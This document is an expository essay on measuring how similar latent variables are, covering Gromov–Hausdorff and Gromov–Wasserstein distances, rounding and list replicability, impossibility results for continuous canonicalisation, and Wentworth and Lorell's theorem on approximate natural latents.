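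For intervals of length a and b, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is |a − b|/2. If we match each point with the point the same fraction of the way along the other interval, all distances scale by the same factor. The largest distance changes the most, by |a − b|, so that is the distortion. No correspondence has a smaller distortion, because if a is the greater length, the endpoints of that interval are a apart and their partners in the other interval are at most b apart. The two latents in our example are therefore 0.1 apart. A constant latent is an interval of length zero, so its distances from them are 0.3 and 0.4.

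The same calculation works for any bounded space and a rescaled copy of it. *Isometry Group of Gromov–Hausdorff Space* (2018) describes the collection of all compact metric spaces as cone-like, with the single-point space at the tip. Each other space traces a ray from the tip as it is scaled up.

### From a distance to a translation

A small Gromov–Hausdorff distance guarantees a map from one latent's values to the other's that nearly preserves distances. An ε-isometry from one space to another is a map that changes no distance by more than ε and whose image comes within ε of every point of the target. It need not be continuous. *Quasi-isometric modification of Gromov-Hausdorff distance* (2026) gives the two standard links between this notion and the distance:

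- If the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is less than ε, there is a 2ε-isometry from the first space to the second.
- If there is an ε-isometry, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is less than 2ε.

The first factor of 2 comes from the half in the definition. A distance below ε means some correspondence has a distortion below 2ε. If we choose one partner f(λ) for every point λ, the map f changes distances by less than 2ε. Every point μ of the second space has some partner λ. Both μ and f(λ) are partners of λ, and λ is at distance zero from itself, so μ and f(λ) are less than 2ε apart.

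For the second link, we match λ with every point within ε of f(λ). The map f changes distances by at most ε, and moving each of the two images by up to ε adds at most 2ε, so the distortion is at most 3ε. Half of this is 1.5ε, which is less than 2ε.

An ε-isometry from one shape to another does not even guarantee one in the opposite direction. If we map a single point to the middle of an interval of length 2ε, no distance changes and every point of the interval is within ε of the image. But any map from the interval to the point shrinks the distance between the endpoints by 2ε, which is more than the ε allowed. An analyst who wants a tolerance relation between shapes, which must be symmetric, should therefore set the threshold on the Gromov–Hausdorff distance.

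If two spaces are at distance zero, there are correspondences between them with arbitrarily small distortion. If both spaces are also compact, a sequence of these correspondences has a limit that preserves all distances, so the spaces are isometric. Every latent with finitely many values forms a compact space. Without compactness, the conclusion can fail. For example, the set of fractions between 0 and 1 is at distance zero from the interval from 0 to 1, but the two can't be matched one-to-one. *Metric measure geometry* (2014) adds that the distance is complete on the isometry classes of compact spaces, so every sequence of compact spaces whose members become arbitrarily close to one another converges to a compact space.

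### Weighting values by probability

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance does not depend on how often each value occurs. Suppose another modeller's latent has the values hot, cold and "broken". The value "broken" occurs on one morning in a thousand, when the first sensor always reads high and the second always reads low. Its prediction is 0.91 from the predictions for hot and cold. Since A has only two values, two of this latent's three values must be matched to the same value of A, and any two of the three are at least 0.80 apart. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.40, the same as the distance from A to a constant.

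Facundo Mémoli's Gromov–Wasserstein distance addresses this by giving each value its probability. *The ultrametric Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021) interprets the probabilities as signalling how important the different regions of an object are. A coupling π replaces the correspondence, so that a value can send part of its probability to one partner and part to another. The average change in distance replaces the worst one. With an exponent p ≥ 1, the distance is

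½ · min over π of (Σ |d(λ,λ′) − d(μ,μ′)|ᵖ π(λ,μ) π(λ′,μ′))^(1/p).

We draw two matched pairs at random and compare the distance between their first members with the distance between their second members. Larger exponents give more weight to the worst mismatches.

With p = 1, the latent with the value "broken" is at most 0.0005 from A. One coupling that gives this bound matches hot with hot and cold with cold, and splits the small probability of "broken" between them. The distances then change noticeably only if one of the two draws is a broken morning, which happens about twice in a thousand. The constant latent is 0.20 from A, which is 400 times that bound.

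The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when some one-to-one matching preserves both distances and probabilities. *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021) points out that the metric space it defines is incomplete. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the example of n equally likely points, all at distance 1 from each other. A latent has this shape if each of its n values predicts a different reading with certainty. If we double n and match each old value with two new ones, two random draws are distinct in one space but identical in the other with probability only 1/(2n). The latents therefore get closer together as n grows, but they have no compact space as a limit. In the Gromov–Hausdorff distance they never get closer than ½, because two values of the larger latent, at distance 1 from each other, must share a partner in the smaller one.

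### The cost of finding the best match

Both distances require a search over all ways of matching. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) shows how difficult this can be for graphs, where the distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between trees with n points is never much more than n, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most n^0.99, even if both trees are almost paths.

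Some special cases are easy. If one graph is a path with n points, and the points must be matched one-to-one, the smallest distortion is n − 1 minus the largest distance in the other graph. As with intervals, the distortion can't be smaller because the ends of the path are n − 1 apart, while their partners are at most that largest distance apart. Breitung and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that always reaches this bound.

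Researchers long described computing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance as NP-hard without a correct proof. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) showed that the minimisation is non-convex for every input, which suggests hardness but does not prove it. In October 2026 Breitung and colleagues gave the first formal proof, which covers every exponent p. A month later *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gave a simpler, independent argument for p = 2 and for a version of the distance that compares squared distances.

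Soh starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route along its links that visits every point once. One space represents a ring of n points, with neighbours at a squared distance of 1 and all other pairs at 2. The other represents the graph, with linked points at a squared distance slightly less than 2 and all other pairs at 2. The best match places as many ring neighbours as possible on linked points of the graph, and it can place all of them there only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Splitting a point's probability among several partners cannot improve the match, because some one-to-one matching is always optimal in this construction.

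In practice, people use algorithms that improve a coupling step by step until no small change helps, and these may stop at a poor match. Any coupling still gives an upper bound on the distance, so a poor match can only overstate how different two latents are. According to Soh, methods based on semidefinite programming often find the true minimum and certify it, but they take much more computation. A latent with only a handful of values doesn't need these methods, because one can try all the possibilities.

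### What shape alone forgets

Suppose a patient is infected with probability one half, and two independent tests each give the right result 90% of the time. The predictions for an infected and a healthy patient are 0.80 apart and equally likely, just like those for a hot and a cold metal plate. The Gromov–Hausdorff and Gromov–Wasserstein distances between the infection latent and the temperature latent are therefore both zero. These distances don't determine whether "hot" corresponds to "infected" or "healthy", since both pairings preserve the distances between predictions equally well.

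This can happen even when the models share observables, because a shape can coincide with its mirror image. Suppose one sensor reads high with probability U, the share of mornings colder than the present one. T(0.10) separates the coldest tenth of mornings from the rest, and predicts a high reading with probability 0.05 for that tenth and 0.55 for the rest. T(0.90) separates the hottest tenth, and predicts 0.95 for that tenth and 0.45 for the rest. For both latents, the two predictions are 0.50 apart and apply to 10% and 90% of mornings, which implies that half of all readings are high. The latents therefore have identical shapes, although T(0.10) indicates unusual cold and T(0.90) indicates unusual heat.

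Mémoli's distance ignores reflections and rotations by design. *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* explains that this is an advantage in shape matching, because a rotated chair is still the same chair. But a latent's meaning depends on the position of its predictions, so a value that makes high readings likely is different from one that makes them unlikely.

When two models share their observables X, we can use this to compare their latents. The predictions of both latents are distributions over X, so they already lie in one space. *Approximate Capture in Gromov-Hausdorff Closed Spaces* (2018) notes that the ordinary Hausdorff distance is enough when all the spaces under study sit inside a common one. Following *Lectures on Hausdorff and Gromov-Hausdorff Distance Geometry* (2020), we define this distance as the smallest r for which every point of each set is within r of some point of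 the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the Hausdorff distance after moving the two sets as close together as possible, so it is never larger.

For the coldest and the hottest tenth, the predictions are {0.05, 0.55} and {0.45, 0.95}. The predictions 0.05 and 0.95 are each 0.40 away from the nearest prediction in the other set, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.40.

The version that uses probabilities is the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each latent's probability as piles of sand at its predictions, this is the least average distance we must move the sand to turn one set of piles into the other. The two latents here are 0.16 apart, which is farther than the 0.09 between either of them and an uninformative latent that always predicts 0.50.

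The Wasserstein distance on predictions also gives the same equivalent latents as Blackwell's criterion. Nasser (2017), in *Topological Structures on DMC spaces*, studies communication channels, which turn an input into a random output. One of his examples is a pair of channels that flip a bit, one with probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε. Their transition probabilities differ, but flipping the output of either channel produces the other. Nasser explains that a channel's equivalence class depends only on how often its output leads to each posterior distribution over the inputs. For a latent, these posteriors are the predictions P(X|λ), and the Wasserstein distance compares how often each prediction occurs. Two latents that agree on the distribution of X are therefore at Wasserstein distance zero exactly when they are at Le Cam distance zero.

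The table lists the results for the examples so far, with p = 1 for the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. A dash means the distance is undefined because the latents have no observables in common.

| Pair of latents | Closest coupling | Le Cam | Gromov–Hausdorff | Gromov–Wasserstein | Wasserstein on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate; plate and a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plate; its 1% estimate | 0 bits | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
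| Plate; an unrelated fair coin | 0 bits | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Coldest tenth; hottest tenth | 0 bits | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Plate; a patient's infection | 0 bits | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The closest coupling is the only method in the table that detects the coin attached to the plate's state, and it detects none of the other differences. Showing that two latents are isomorphic, and not merely equally informative, still requires a joint distribution or an argument that constrains it.

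### Comparing learned representations

Researchers use Gromov–Wasserstein distances to compare the internal representations of AI models, which seldom have matching coordinates or even the same number of dimensions. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) applies them to vision and language models. To justify this choice, it gives the example of two sets of points that differ only in position. Comparing the points directly makes the sets look different, but comparing the distances within each set shows that they match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses the same distance to compare language models with human brain data.

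The loss of reference matters when we already know which points belong together, as when a person and a model process the same words. Searching for the best match ignores that known pairing, so a low distance could come from pairing the wrong words. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* also reports centred kernel alignment, a score that keeps the known pairing by comparing the similarities between items in one space with those between the same items in the other.

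If no pairing is known, the geometry may be the only basis for comparison. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) treats two languages as clouds of word vectors and proposes a Gromov–Wasserstein distance based on the inner products within each cloud. It calls a distance of zero both necessary and sufficient for lossless translation at the level of this geometry. A zero distance means that some one-to-one matching preserves all the inner products, but this doesn't guarantee that the matching preserves meaning. A symmetric cloud has several such matchings, and at most one of them can give every word its right meaning. The plate and the patient are the smallest example. Real vocabularies may be irregular enough to rule out most symmetries, and researchers have used the distance to align word vectors across languages without a dictionary. Checking the alignment still requires information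 from outside the geometry, such as a few words whose translations are already known.

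## Can one representative stand for all latents near it?

Among exactly isomorphic latents, a fixed rule can choose a canonical representative, and any two modellers who apply the rule will choose the same one. If a similar rule always gave approximately isomorphic latents the same representative, modellers could replace their latents with the representatives and ignore the small differences. Having the same representative is an equivalence relation under any such rule, so it would also be transitive.

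### Rounding and its boundaries

The obvious rule is for each modeller to round the threshold, say to the nearest multiple of 0.05. T(0.5249) then becomes T(0.50) and T(0.5251) becomes T(0.55), so two latents only 0.003 bits apart get representatives 0.24 bits apart. T(0.4751) and T(0.5249) both become T(0.50), although they are 0.24 bits apart.

On a continuum, as we saw, a partition that never separates two latents within a fixed tolerance must put all latents in one class. The same is true under a weaker condition, where each latent has its own margin, however narrow, within which the representative does not change. Suppose we start at any latent, such as T(0.50), and raise the threshold, and the stretch with the same representative ends at some threshold t. T(t) also has a margin, so the latents just below and just above t have the same representative, and the stretch cannot end there.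 Every latent therefore has the same representative. This holds on any connected space, meaning one that cannot be split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets.

Modellers who work from data face the same obstacle. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for estimating the bias of a coin. Suppose that for each possible bias, a procedure given n tosses outputs one canonical estimate, within ε of the true bias, with probability at least 2/3. Now take a row of coins whose biases rise in steps of 1/(10n). One step changes the probability of any event in n tosses by at most 0.1, so the procedure outputs one coin's canonical estimate for the next coin with probability at least 0.56. It outputs the next coin's own canonical estimate with probability at least 0.66. The two estimates must be equal, because the probabilities of two different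 outputs can't add up to more than 1. Repeating this along the row gives every coin the same estimate, which is impossible once the biases at the two ends differ by more than 2ε.

### How many cells have to meet

Since boundaries are unavoidable, we can try to limit how many representatives are used near any one latent. On a line, the limit is two. The problem gets harder when a latent depends on several numbers. For example, a modeller who sorts the plate's temperature into d + 1 grades has to choose d thresholds.

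*The Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) treats a rounding rule as a partition of space into cells, each with one representative. Rounding every coordinate separately produces a grid of cubes, and in d dimensions 2ᵈ cubes meet at each corner. On a floor of square tiles, four tiles meet at each corner, but only three meet if we shift every other row by half a tile, as bricklayers do. A square box that extends a quarter of a tile's width in each direction from its centre then never touches more than three tiles. The paper constructs such partitions in every dimension, with at most d + 1 cells within 1/(2d) of a cell's width of any point, measured along each coordinate.

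In any partition into cells of bounded size, at least d + 1 cells meet at some point. This follows from a theorem that goes back to Lebesgue and Sperner. If we colour a d-dimensional cube with finitely many colours, and no colour touches two opposite faces, then at least d + 1 colours meet at some point. To apply the theorem, we take a cube wider than any cell and give each cell its own colour. The result requires the bound on size. Concentric rings of equal thickness meet only two at a time, but the outer rings are very large, so most of their members are far from any representative we choose.

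Keeping the number of cells near every point small requires a small margin. *Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) proves that if cells have width 1 and no point has more than k of them within a margin r, then k is at least (1 + 2r)ᵈ, where d is the number of thresholds. With a hundred thresholds and a margin of a tenth of the cell width, some point has at least about 83 million cells within the margin. The brick-like partition has at most 101, but its margin is 1/200 of the cell width.

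### A short list in place of one answer

Dixon and colleagues turn this into a standard for learning. They call a procedure k-list replicable if, for every possible truth, there is a list of at most k good answers that almost always contains the procedure's output. The list may depend on the truth but not on the data. Modellers who use such a procedure on different data will rarely get more than k different answers between them.

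For one coin, two answers are enough, because the procedure estimates the bias to within ε/2 and rounds it to the nearest multiple of ε. For d coins, the brick-like partition gives a list of d + 1 answers, and Dixon and colleagues prove that d are never enough if the procedure must succeed with high probability. We can see why by colouring each combination of biases according to the procedure's likeliest good output. Good outputs are within ε of the truth, so no colour touches opposite faces of a cube more than 2ε wide, and d + 1 colours must therefore meet at some point. Each of these d + 1 outputs is the likeliest good one for some biases arbitrarily close to that point. A tiny change in the biases barely changes the probability of each output, so all d + 1 must also be fairly likely at the point itself, and the list for that point has to include them.

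Two modellers can disagree even when the list of possible answers is short. If the list has k equally likely answers, two independent runs match with probability 1/k. For a coin whose bias lies on a boundary, they match half the time.

Short lists also require more data. Estimating d biases to within ε takes about d/ε² tosses in total. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a list of d + 1 answers requires about d²/ε² tosses, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred coins need a hundred times as many tosses as estimation alone. The earlier method needed about d³/ε², because it estimated every bias accurately enough to fit the narrow margins of the brick-like partition. Longer lists need fewer tosses, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the list's length. With 2ᵈ answers, the number an ordinary grid produces, the total returns to about d/ε².

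Accepting larger errors may not shorten the list. Suppose there are d kinds of morning, a yes-or-no latent may have any pattern of values across them, and a learner has to recover the pattern from examples. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) raised the question of whether a learner that may err 49% of the time could manage with far fewer than d answers. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) proved that the shortest possible list for this family of latents has exactly d answers at every permitted error rate below one half, the error rate of random guessing.

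### Turning a line through half a circle

So far we have required near latents to share a representative. A weaker requirement is that near latents have similar representatives. For thresholds this is trivial, because each latent can represent itself. But choosing a representative also means choosing labels, and for some families of latents this can't be done consistently.

Suppose the wind is equally likely to come from any direction, and a latent records "yes" if it comes from the eastern half of the compass and "no" if it comes from the western half. If the line between the halves turns clockwise by one degree and the labels turn with it, the new latent disagrees with the old one one time in 180. The conditional entropy of each latent given the other is then about 0.05 bits.

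After 90 such steps, "yes" means the southern half. This latent is independent of the original, and the two are one bit apart. After 180 steps, the line runs north to south again, so the latent is isomorphic to the original, but "yes" now means west.

Each step has an obvious translation, "yes" to "yes" and "no" to "no", which fails with probability 1/180. Adding the errors over 180 steps gives an upper bound of 1 on the error of the combined translation, which reaches that bound because it is wrong every morning. But the latents at the two ends are at distance zero, and a modeller who compared them directly would find that swapping the labels translates one perfectly into the other.

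Any fixed labelling rule must therefore swap the "yes" and "no" halves at some point when the line turns only slightly. We can describe a choice of labels by the direction at the middle of the "yes" half. Each dividing line allows two such directions, opposite each other. If small turns of the line always led to small changes in the labelled latent, this direction would turn with the line and never jump to its opposite. After half a turn, the line would be back where it began but the direction would be reversed, so the rule would give the same line two different labellings.

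For the plate, we gave the label 1 to the value that makes a high reading more likely. If we apply the same rule to a sensor that tends to read high when the wind is northerly, the "yes" half is the one that contains north. The rule fails when the line runs exactly north to south, because both halves make a high reading equally likely. If the line turns from half a degree on one side of north to half a degree on the other, the labels change on 179 mornings out of 180.

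The jump loses no information, because exchanging labels is an exact isomorphism, but it matters to anyone who relies on the labels, such as the owner of a greenhouse whose windows close automatically on "yes". The jump can be avoided if the family of latents does not go all the way round. For lines within 80 degrees of east–west, the rule based on north never produces a tie.

### Symmetries that allow no continuous choice

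Designers of neural networks face the same difficulty when one object has many equivalent descriptions. For example, a molecule stays the same when one rotates it or reorders the list of its atoms. A common solution is canonicalisation, which converts every description into a standard one before it is given to the network. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, ask when canonicalisation can be continuous, so that small changes in the object lead to small changes in its standard description.

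One representative can sometimes stand for all latents near it. To ignore where a set of points is, we can subtract the first point's position from all of them. To ignore the order of a list of numbers, we can sort it. But sorting fails for points in the plane, because if we list them from left to right, two points that are almost directly above one another can swap places in the list after a tiny movement. Dym and colleagues prove that every rule for choosing an order has such jumps when there are two or more points in two or more dimensions. They prove the same for rotations when there are at least as many points as dimensions.

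Their simplest proof concerns numbers that count as equivalent when they differ by a whole number, as 0.3 and 1.3 do. The classes form a circle, because moving from 0 to 1 leads back to the same class. A continuous rule that picked one number from each class would turn a trip once round this circle into a trip along the number line that ends where it started. Any such trip can shrink gradually to a point without leaving the line. Converting the numbers back into classes would then shrink the trip round the circle to a point without leaving the circle, which is impossible.

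One can also feed the network several versions of each input and average its outputs. The set of versions is called a frame, and canonicalisation uses a frame of size one. Dym and colleagues show that for some symmetries, averaging preserves continuity only if it includes every version. Their result requires a finite group of symmetries, a connected space of inputs, and that every symmetry except doing nothing changes every input. The wind example meets all three conditions. The labelled latents form a circle, and exchanging "yes" and "no" always changes the labelled latent. The only continuous average gives equal weight to both labellings, so it discards whatever depends on which half is "yes".

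Their remedy is to let the weights vary with the input. For the wind, one rule could label the half containing north "yes", and another the half containing east. We give each rule a weight that falls to zero as the dividing line approaches the direction the rule uses, and then average the results. Each rule has no influence when its answer changes, so the average changes smoothly. But when the line runs from northeast to southwest, the two rules disagree and have equal weight, so the labels cancel. Any continuous weighting has a line where the labels cancel, because a labelling with more than half the weight has less than half after the line makes half a turn, so its weight must equal one half somewhere in between.

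Dym and colleagues sort points in the plane along several directions and weight each sorting by the smallest gap between any two points along that direction. A sorting's weight therefore approaches zero as two points get close to swapping places in it. A hundred distinct points need at most 198 directions, whereas an unweighted frame would need all 100! orderings, a 158-digit number.

They tested this on handwritten digits, each converted into a hundred points in random order. A small network that received the points in that order recognised 25.5% of the digits, and sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%. The better of two weighted frames reached 88.7% when it averaged 25 random draws, but only 74.2% with a single draw. So continuity improved accuracy by about three percentage points, but required running the network 25 times for each digit.

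*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) restores continuity by letting the standard form depend on the network as well as the input. One version uses whichever description of an input gives a classifier its highest output. The maximum of finitely many continuous outputs is continuous, even where the description that produces it changes. But two networks may lead to different descriptions of the same object, so the method doesn't give two modellers a common representative. This is harmless if only the final output matters.

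### Sharing a random grid

Rounding becomes more useful if the position of the grid is random. Suppose the grid lines are w apart, and two modellers shift the whole grid by the same random amount, uniform between 0 and w. Two thresholds that differ by δ, where δ is at most w, get different representatives only if a grid line falls between them, which happens with probability δ/w. Rounding is no longer bound to fail at particular thresholds.

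With width w = 0.10, the thresholds 0.50 and 0.51 get different representatives 10% of the time. A representative can be up to 0.05 away from the original threshold, which is 0.24 bits near 0.50. Doubling the width halves the probability of separation to 5%, but the representative can then be up to 0.39 bits away. For a given width, the probability that a group of thresholds is split depends only on the group's total span. For 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it is 20% when w = 0.10.

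The modellers must agree on the random shift before rounding, because their grids usually differ if each draws a separate one. Dixon and colleagues measure how much randomness the modellers have to share. To estimate d biases with failure probability δ, their procedure uses about log₂(d/δ) shared random bits, which is 14 bits for a hundred coins and a 1% chance of failure. The procedure also needs far more tosses than ordinary estimation.

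With many thresholds, the shape of the cells matters. A randomly shifted grid of unit cubes in d dimensions can separate two points a small distance δ apart with probability up to √d · δ. The probability is highest when the points differ equally in every coordinate. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) uses a rounding scheme based on foams, whose rounded cells have much less surface, so a boundary is less likely to fall between two nearby points. This keeps the probability of separation below about 6.3δ in any number of dimensions, though rounding can move a point by as much as √d. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) proves a general equivalence between estimation with shared randomness and approximate tilings with small surface area.

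If one modeller can send the other a message, random shifts are unnecessary. *Error Resilient Space Partitioning* (2020) calls this consistent rounding. Suppose the first modeller rounds a measurement to the nearest whole number, gets 0, and reports only that the result is even. The second then rounds to the nearest even number, so any measurement between −1 and 1 also gives 0. The two always agree if their measurements differ by less than 0.5. But the representative now depends on the message as well as the latent, and passing the message along a chain does not restore transitivity. If three modellers measure 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35, the first two get 0 and the third gets 2.

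### Comparing everything with one reference

Another option is to choose one reference latent R and accept any latent within ε of it as a substitute. By the triangle inequality, any two accepted latents are within 2ε of each other. This bound holds however many modellers there are, because each compares a latent directly with R, so errors don't accumulate along a chain.

If R is T(0.51) and ε is 0.08 bits, this accepts thresholds from about 0.498 to 0.522. The thresholds at the two ends are 0.14 bits apart, within the guaranteed 0.16. The guarantee can't be improved in general, because if R is the state of the plate with one 0.05-bit coin attached, then the state alone and the state with two coins are each 0.05 bits from R and 0.10 bits from each other.

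If a new reference is within η of the old one, every latent already accepted is still within ε + η of the new one. But repeated replacements can drift away from the original, as any other chain can, so it is safer to keep the original reference and compare every new candidate with it.

A single reference gives no guarantee about latents farther than ε away. About two dozen references would put every threshold from 0.50 to 1.00 within 0.08 bits of at least one, but many thresholds would be near two of them. Assigning each threshold to its nearest reference gives it a unique representative, but also brings back the boundaries between groups. The 2ε guarantee also holds for badly chosen references. If R records irrelevant coin flips, for example, all latents near it will contain most of the same irrelevant information.

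### Sorting into buckets

A rule with boundaries can still be worthwhile for grouping many objects because it is easy to compute. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, use such rules to reduce the number of states an agent must consider. The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) groups states when each action's value differs by at most ε between them.

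This relation is not transitive, and finding the fewest groups that respect it is NP-hard, so *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced it with a transitive one. The new relation divides the range of possible values into buckets of width w and groups two states if, for every action, their values fall into the same bucket. David Abel, one of the paper's authors, explains in a post of the same title that transitivity avoids the search for the smallest set of cliques. Checking each pair of states once is enough to form the groups. Single linkage also produces classes quickly, but unlike buckets, it can group two states whose values for some action differ by more than w.

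*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Abel's dissertation, gives two bounds on the total reward an agent can lose by acting on the groups instead of the states. In one, if rewards are at most R and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, the loss is at most 2wR/(1 − γ)². With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, this is 2 out of a possible 10. The bound is conservative, but it shows how quickly small errors in value can add up over many steps.

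Buckets can also produce more groups than necessary. With w = ε, a bucket boundary for each action can cut every original group in two, so four actions can produce up to 2⁴ = 16 times the minimum number of groups. The brick-like partition would cut each original group into at most five pieces, but its cells would have to be four times as wide, making the bound on lost reward four times as large.

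## How different can two approximate natural latents be?

Wentworth and Lorell consider only latents that meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy, whereas rounding rules and reference latents are ways to find substitutes for whatever latents the modellers propose. Any two latents that meet both conditions with small errors are close to each other, even if neither modeller has seen the other's latent.

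### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables when they are independent given Λ. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 2,000 times. Let X1 be the first 1,000 rolls and X2 the second 1,000. X1 helps predict X2, but only because it gives information about the bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them.

The mediation error is the KL divergence from the true distribution of latent and observables to the one in which the observables are independent given the latent. For two observables, it equals the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), the number of bits they still share once Λ is known.

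A latent is redundant when each observable alone determines it. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). In the die example, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* points out that either batch gives a good estimate of the bias "to reasonable precision". (A looser, stochastic form of redundancy requires only that each observable tell as much about the latent as all of them do. It allows a latent to include unrelated noise, so it can't guarantee isomorphism.)

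A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, exactly or within stated errors. Both conditions are needed because a mediator can include irrelevant information, such as a coin flip added to the state of the plate, and a redundant variable can be a constant, which any observable determines but which carries no information. For the plate's two sensors, a constant has a redundancy error of zero and a mediation error of 0.32 bits, which is all the information the readings share. The state of the plate has a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

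More sensors improve on this. Suppose the plate has twenty sensors, each right 90% of the time, and X1 and X2 are the readings of ten sensors each. The state still mediates exactly between X1 and X2, and given either one, specifying the state takes only 0.0027 more bits.

### A mediator determines a redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem concerns two latents, one for each condition. If Λ has a mediation error of at most ε_med, and Λ′ has a redundancy error of at most ε_red, then

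H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2. Any information found in both X1 and X2 must have come through the pipe, so Λ must contain it.

The proof takes a few lines of information theory. We first split the uncertainty about Λ′ according to whether X1 would resolve it:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X1) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ).

The first term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well can't raise the average uncertainty, so it is at most ε_red. The second term can only grow if we add X2 to Λ′, and the chain rule then divides it in two:

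I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).

I(X2;X1|Λ) is the mediation error. The other part is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), since X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains given Λ and X2. This entropy is again at most ε_red. Adding the three bounds gives the theorem.

The assumptions concern only how each latent relates to the observables. Λ and Λ′ can therefore come from separate models, as long as both models give the observables the same distribution. The bound then holds for every joint distribution that agrees with both models. This theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between such latents, whereas the closest coupling gave only a lower limit.

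One latent can determine another without being determined by it. For example, two distant chunks of a gas are independent given its pressure and temperature, and either chunk reveals whether the gas is above 50°C. Pressure and temperature must therefore determine whether the gas is above 50°C, but knowing whether it is above 50°C is not enough to determine its pressure and temperature.

When Λ is an exact natural latent, every mediator determines it, and it determines every redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition would let a modeller guarantee that every mediator another modeller might use determines her latent. X1 is a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. A latent that every mediator determines must therefore be a function of X1 and also of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

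### How errors pass through the diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams in which each variable has arrows coming from the variables it depends on. Each diagram represents a product of conditional distributions, one per variable. The diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to that product. For example, the mediation diagram has arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2. The test described at the start for whether B determines A is a diagram with arrows from B to two copies of A, and its error is H(A|B).

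Four rules govern how the errors change. The Frankenstein rule lets us build a new diagram by taking the arrows into each variable from any one of several old diagrams, as long as some ordering of the variables fits all the old diagrams. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of the old diagrams' errors. This sum usually overstates the error, because each error is a KL divergence that splits into one non-negative term per variable, and the new diagram uses only one of the old diagrams' terms for each variable.

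Factorisation transfer adds no error. If a distribution Q fits a diagram exactly, and the true distribution P has a KL divergence of ε from Q, then P fits the same diagram to within ε. This is because, of all the distributions that fit the diagram, the one built from P's own conditional probabilities is closest to P. The bookkeeping rule also adds no error. It replaces a diagram with a less restrictive one, for instance by adding an arrow.

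In this proof, only the dangly bit lemma adds error. It attaches a copy of a variable Y to a variable X already in the diagram. This increases the error by the information that Y shares with the rest of the diagram once X is known, which is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty left in Y.

The proof starts from the mediation diagram, which has error ε_med. Attaching one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2 adds ε_red per copy. Marginalizing out X1 and X2 then leaves a diagram with arrows from Λ to two copies of Λ′. The error is a KL divergence, so this step can't increase it. The remaining diagram's error is H(Λ′|Λ), so H(Λ′|Λ) is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

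These errors add up even though KL divergences violate the triangle inequality, because each rule measures the new diagram against the true distribution P. No rule uses the divergence from one approximation to another.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it a thousand times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another thousand flips. Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero.

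The first batch determines its own median exactly, but the second batch determines that median only approximately. Summing over all 1,001² pairs of head counts gives H(Λ′|X2) = 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias falls in that range 6% of the time, and the first batch's median is then about equally likely to take either value.

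By the theorem, with ε_red = 0.058, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. In the proof above, the two redundancy errors enter separately, as H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). The first is zero here, so the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.041 bits. It is lower than the bound because predicting the median from the bias involves only the randomness of the first batch, while predicting it from the second batch involves the randomness of both.

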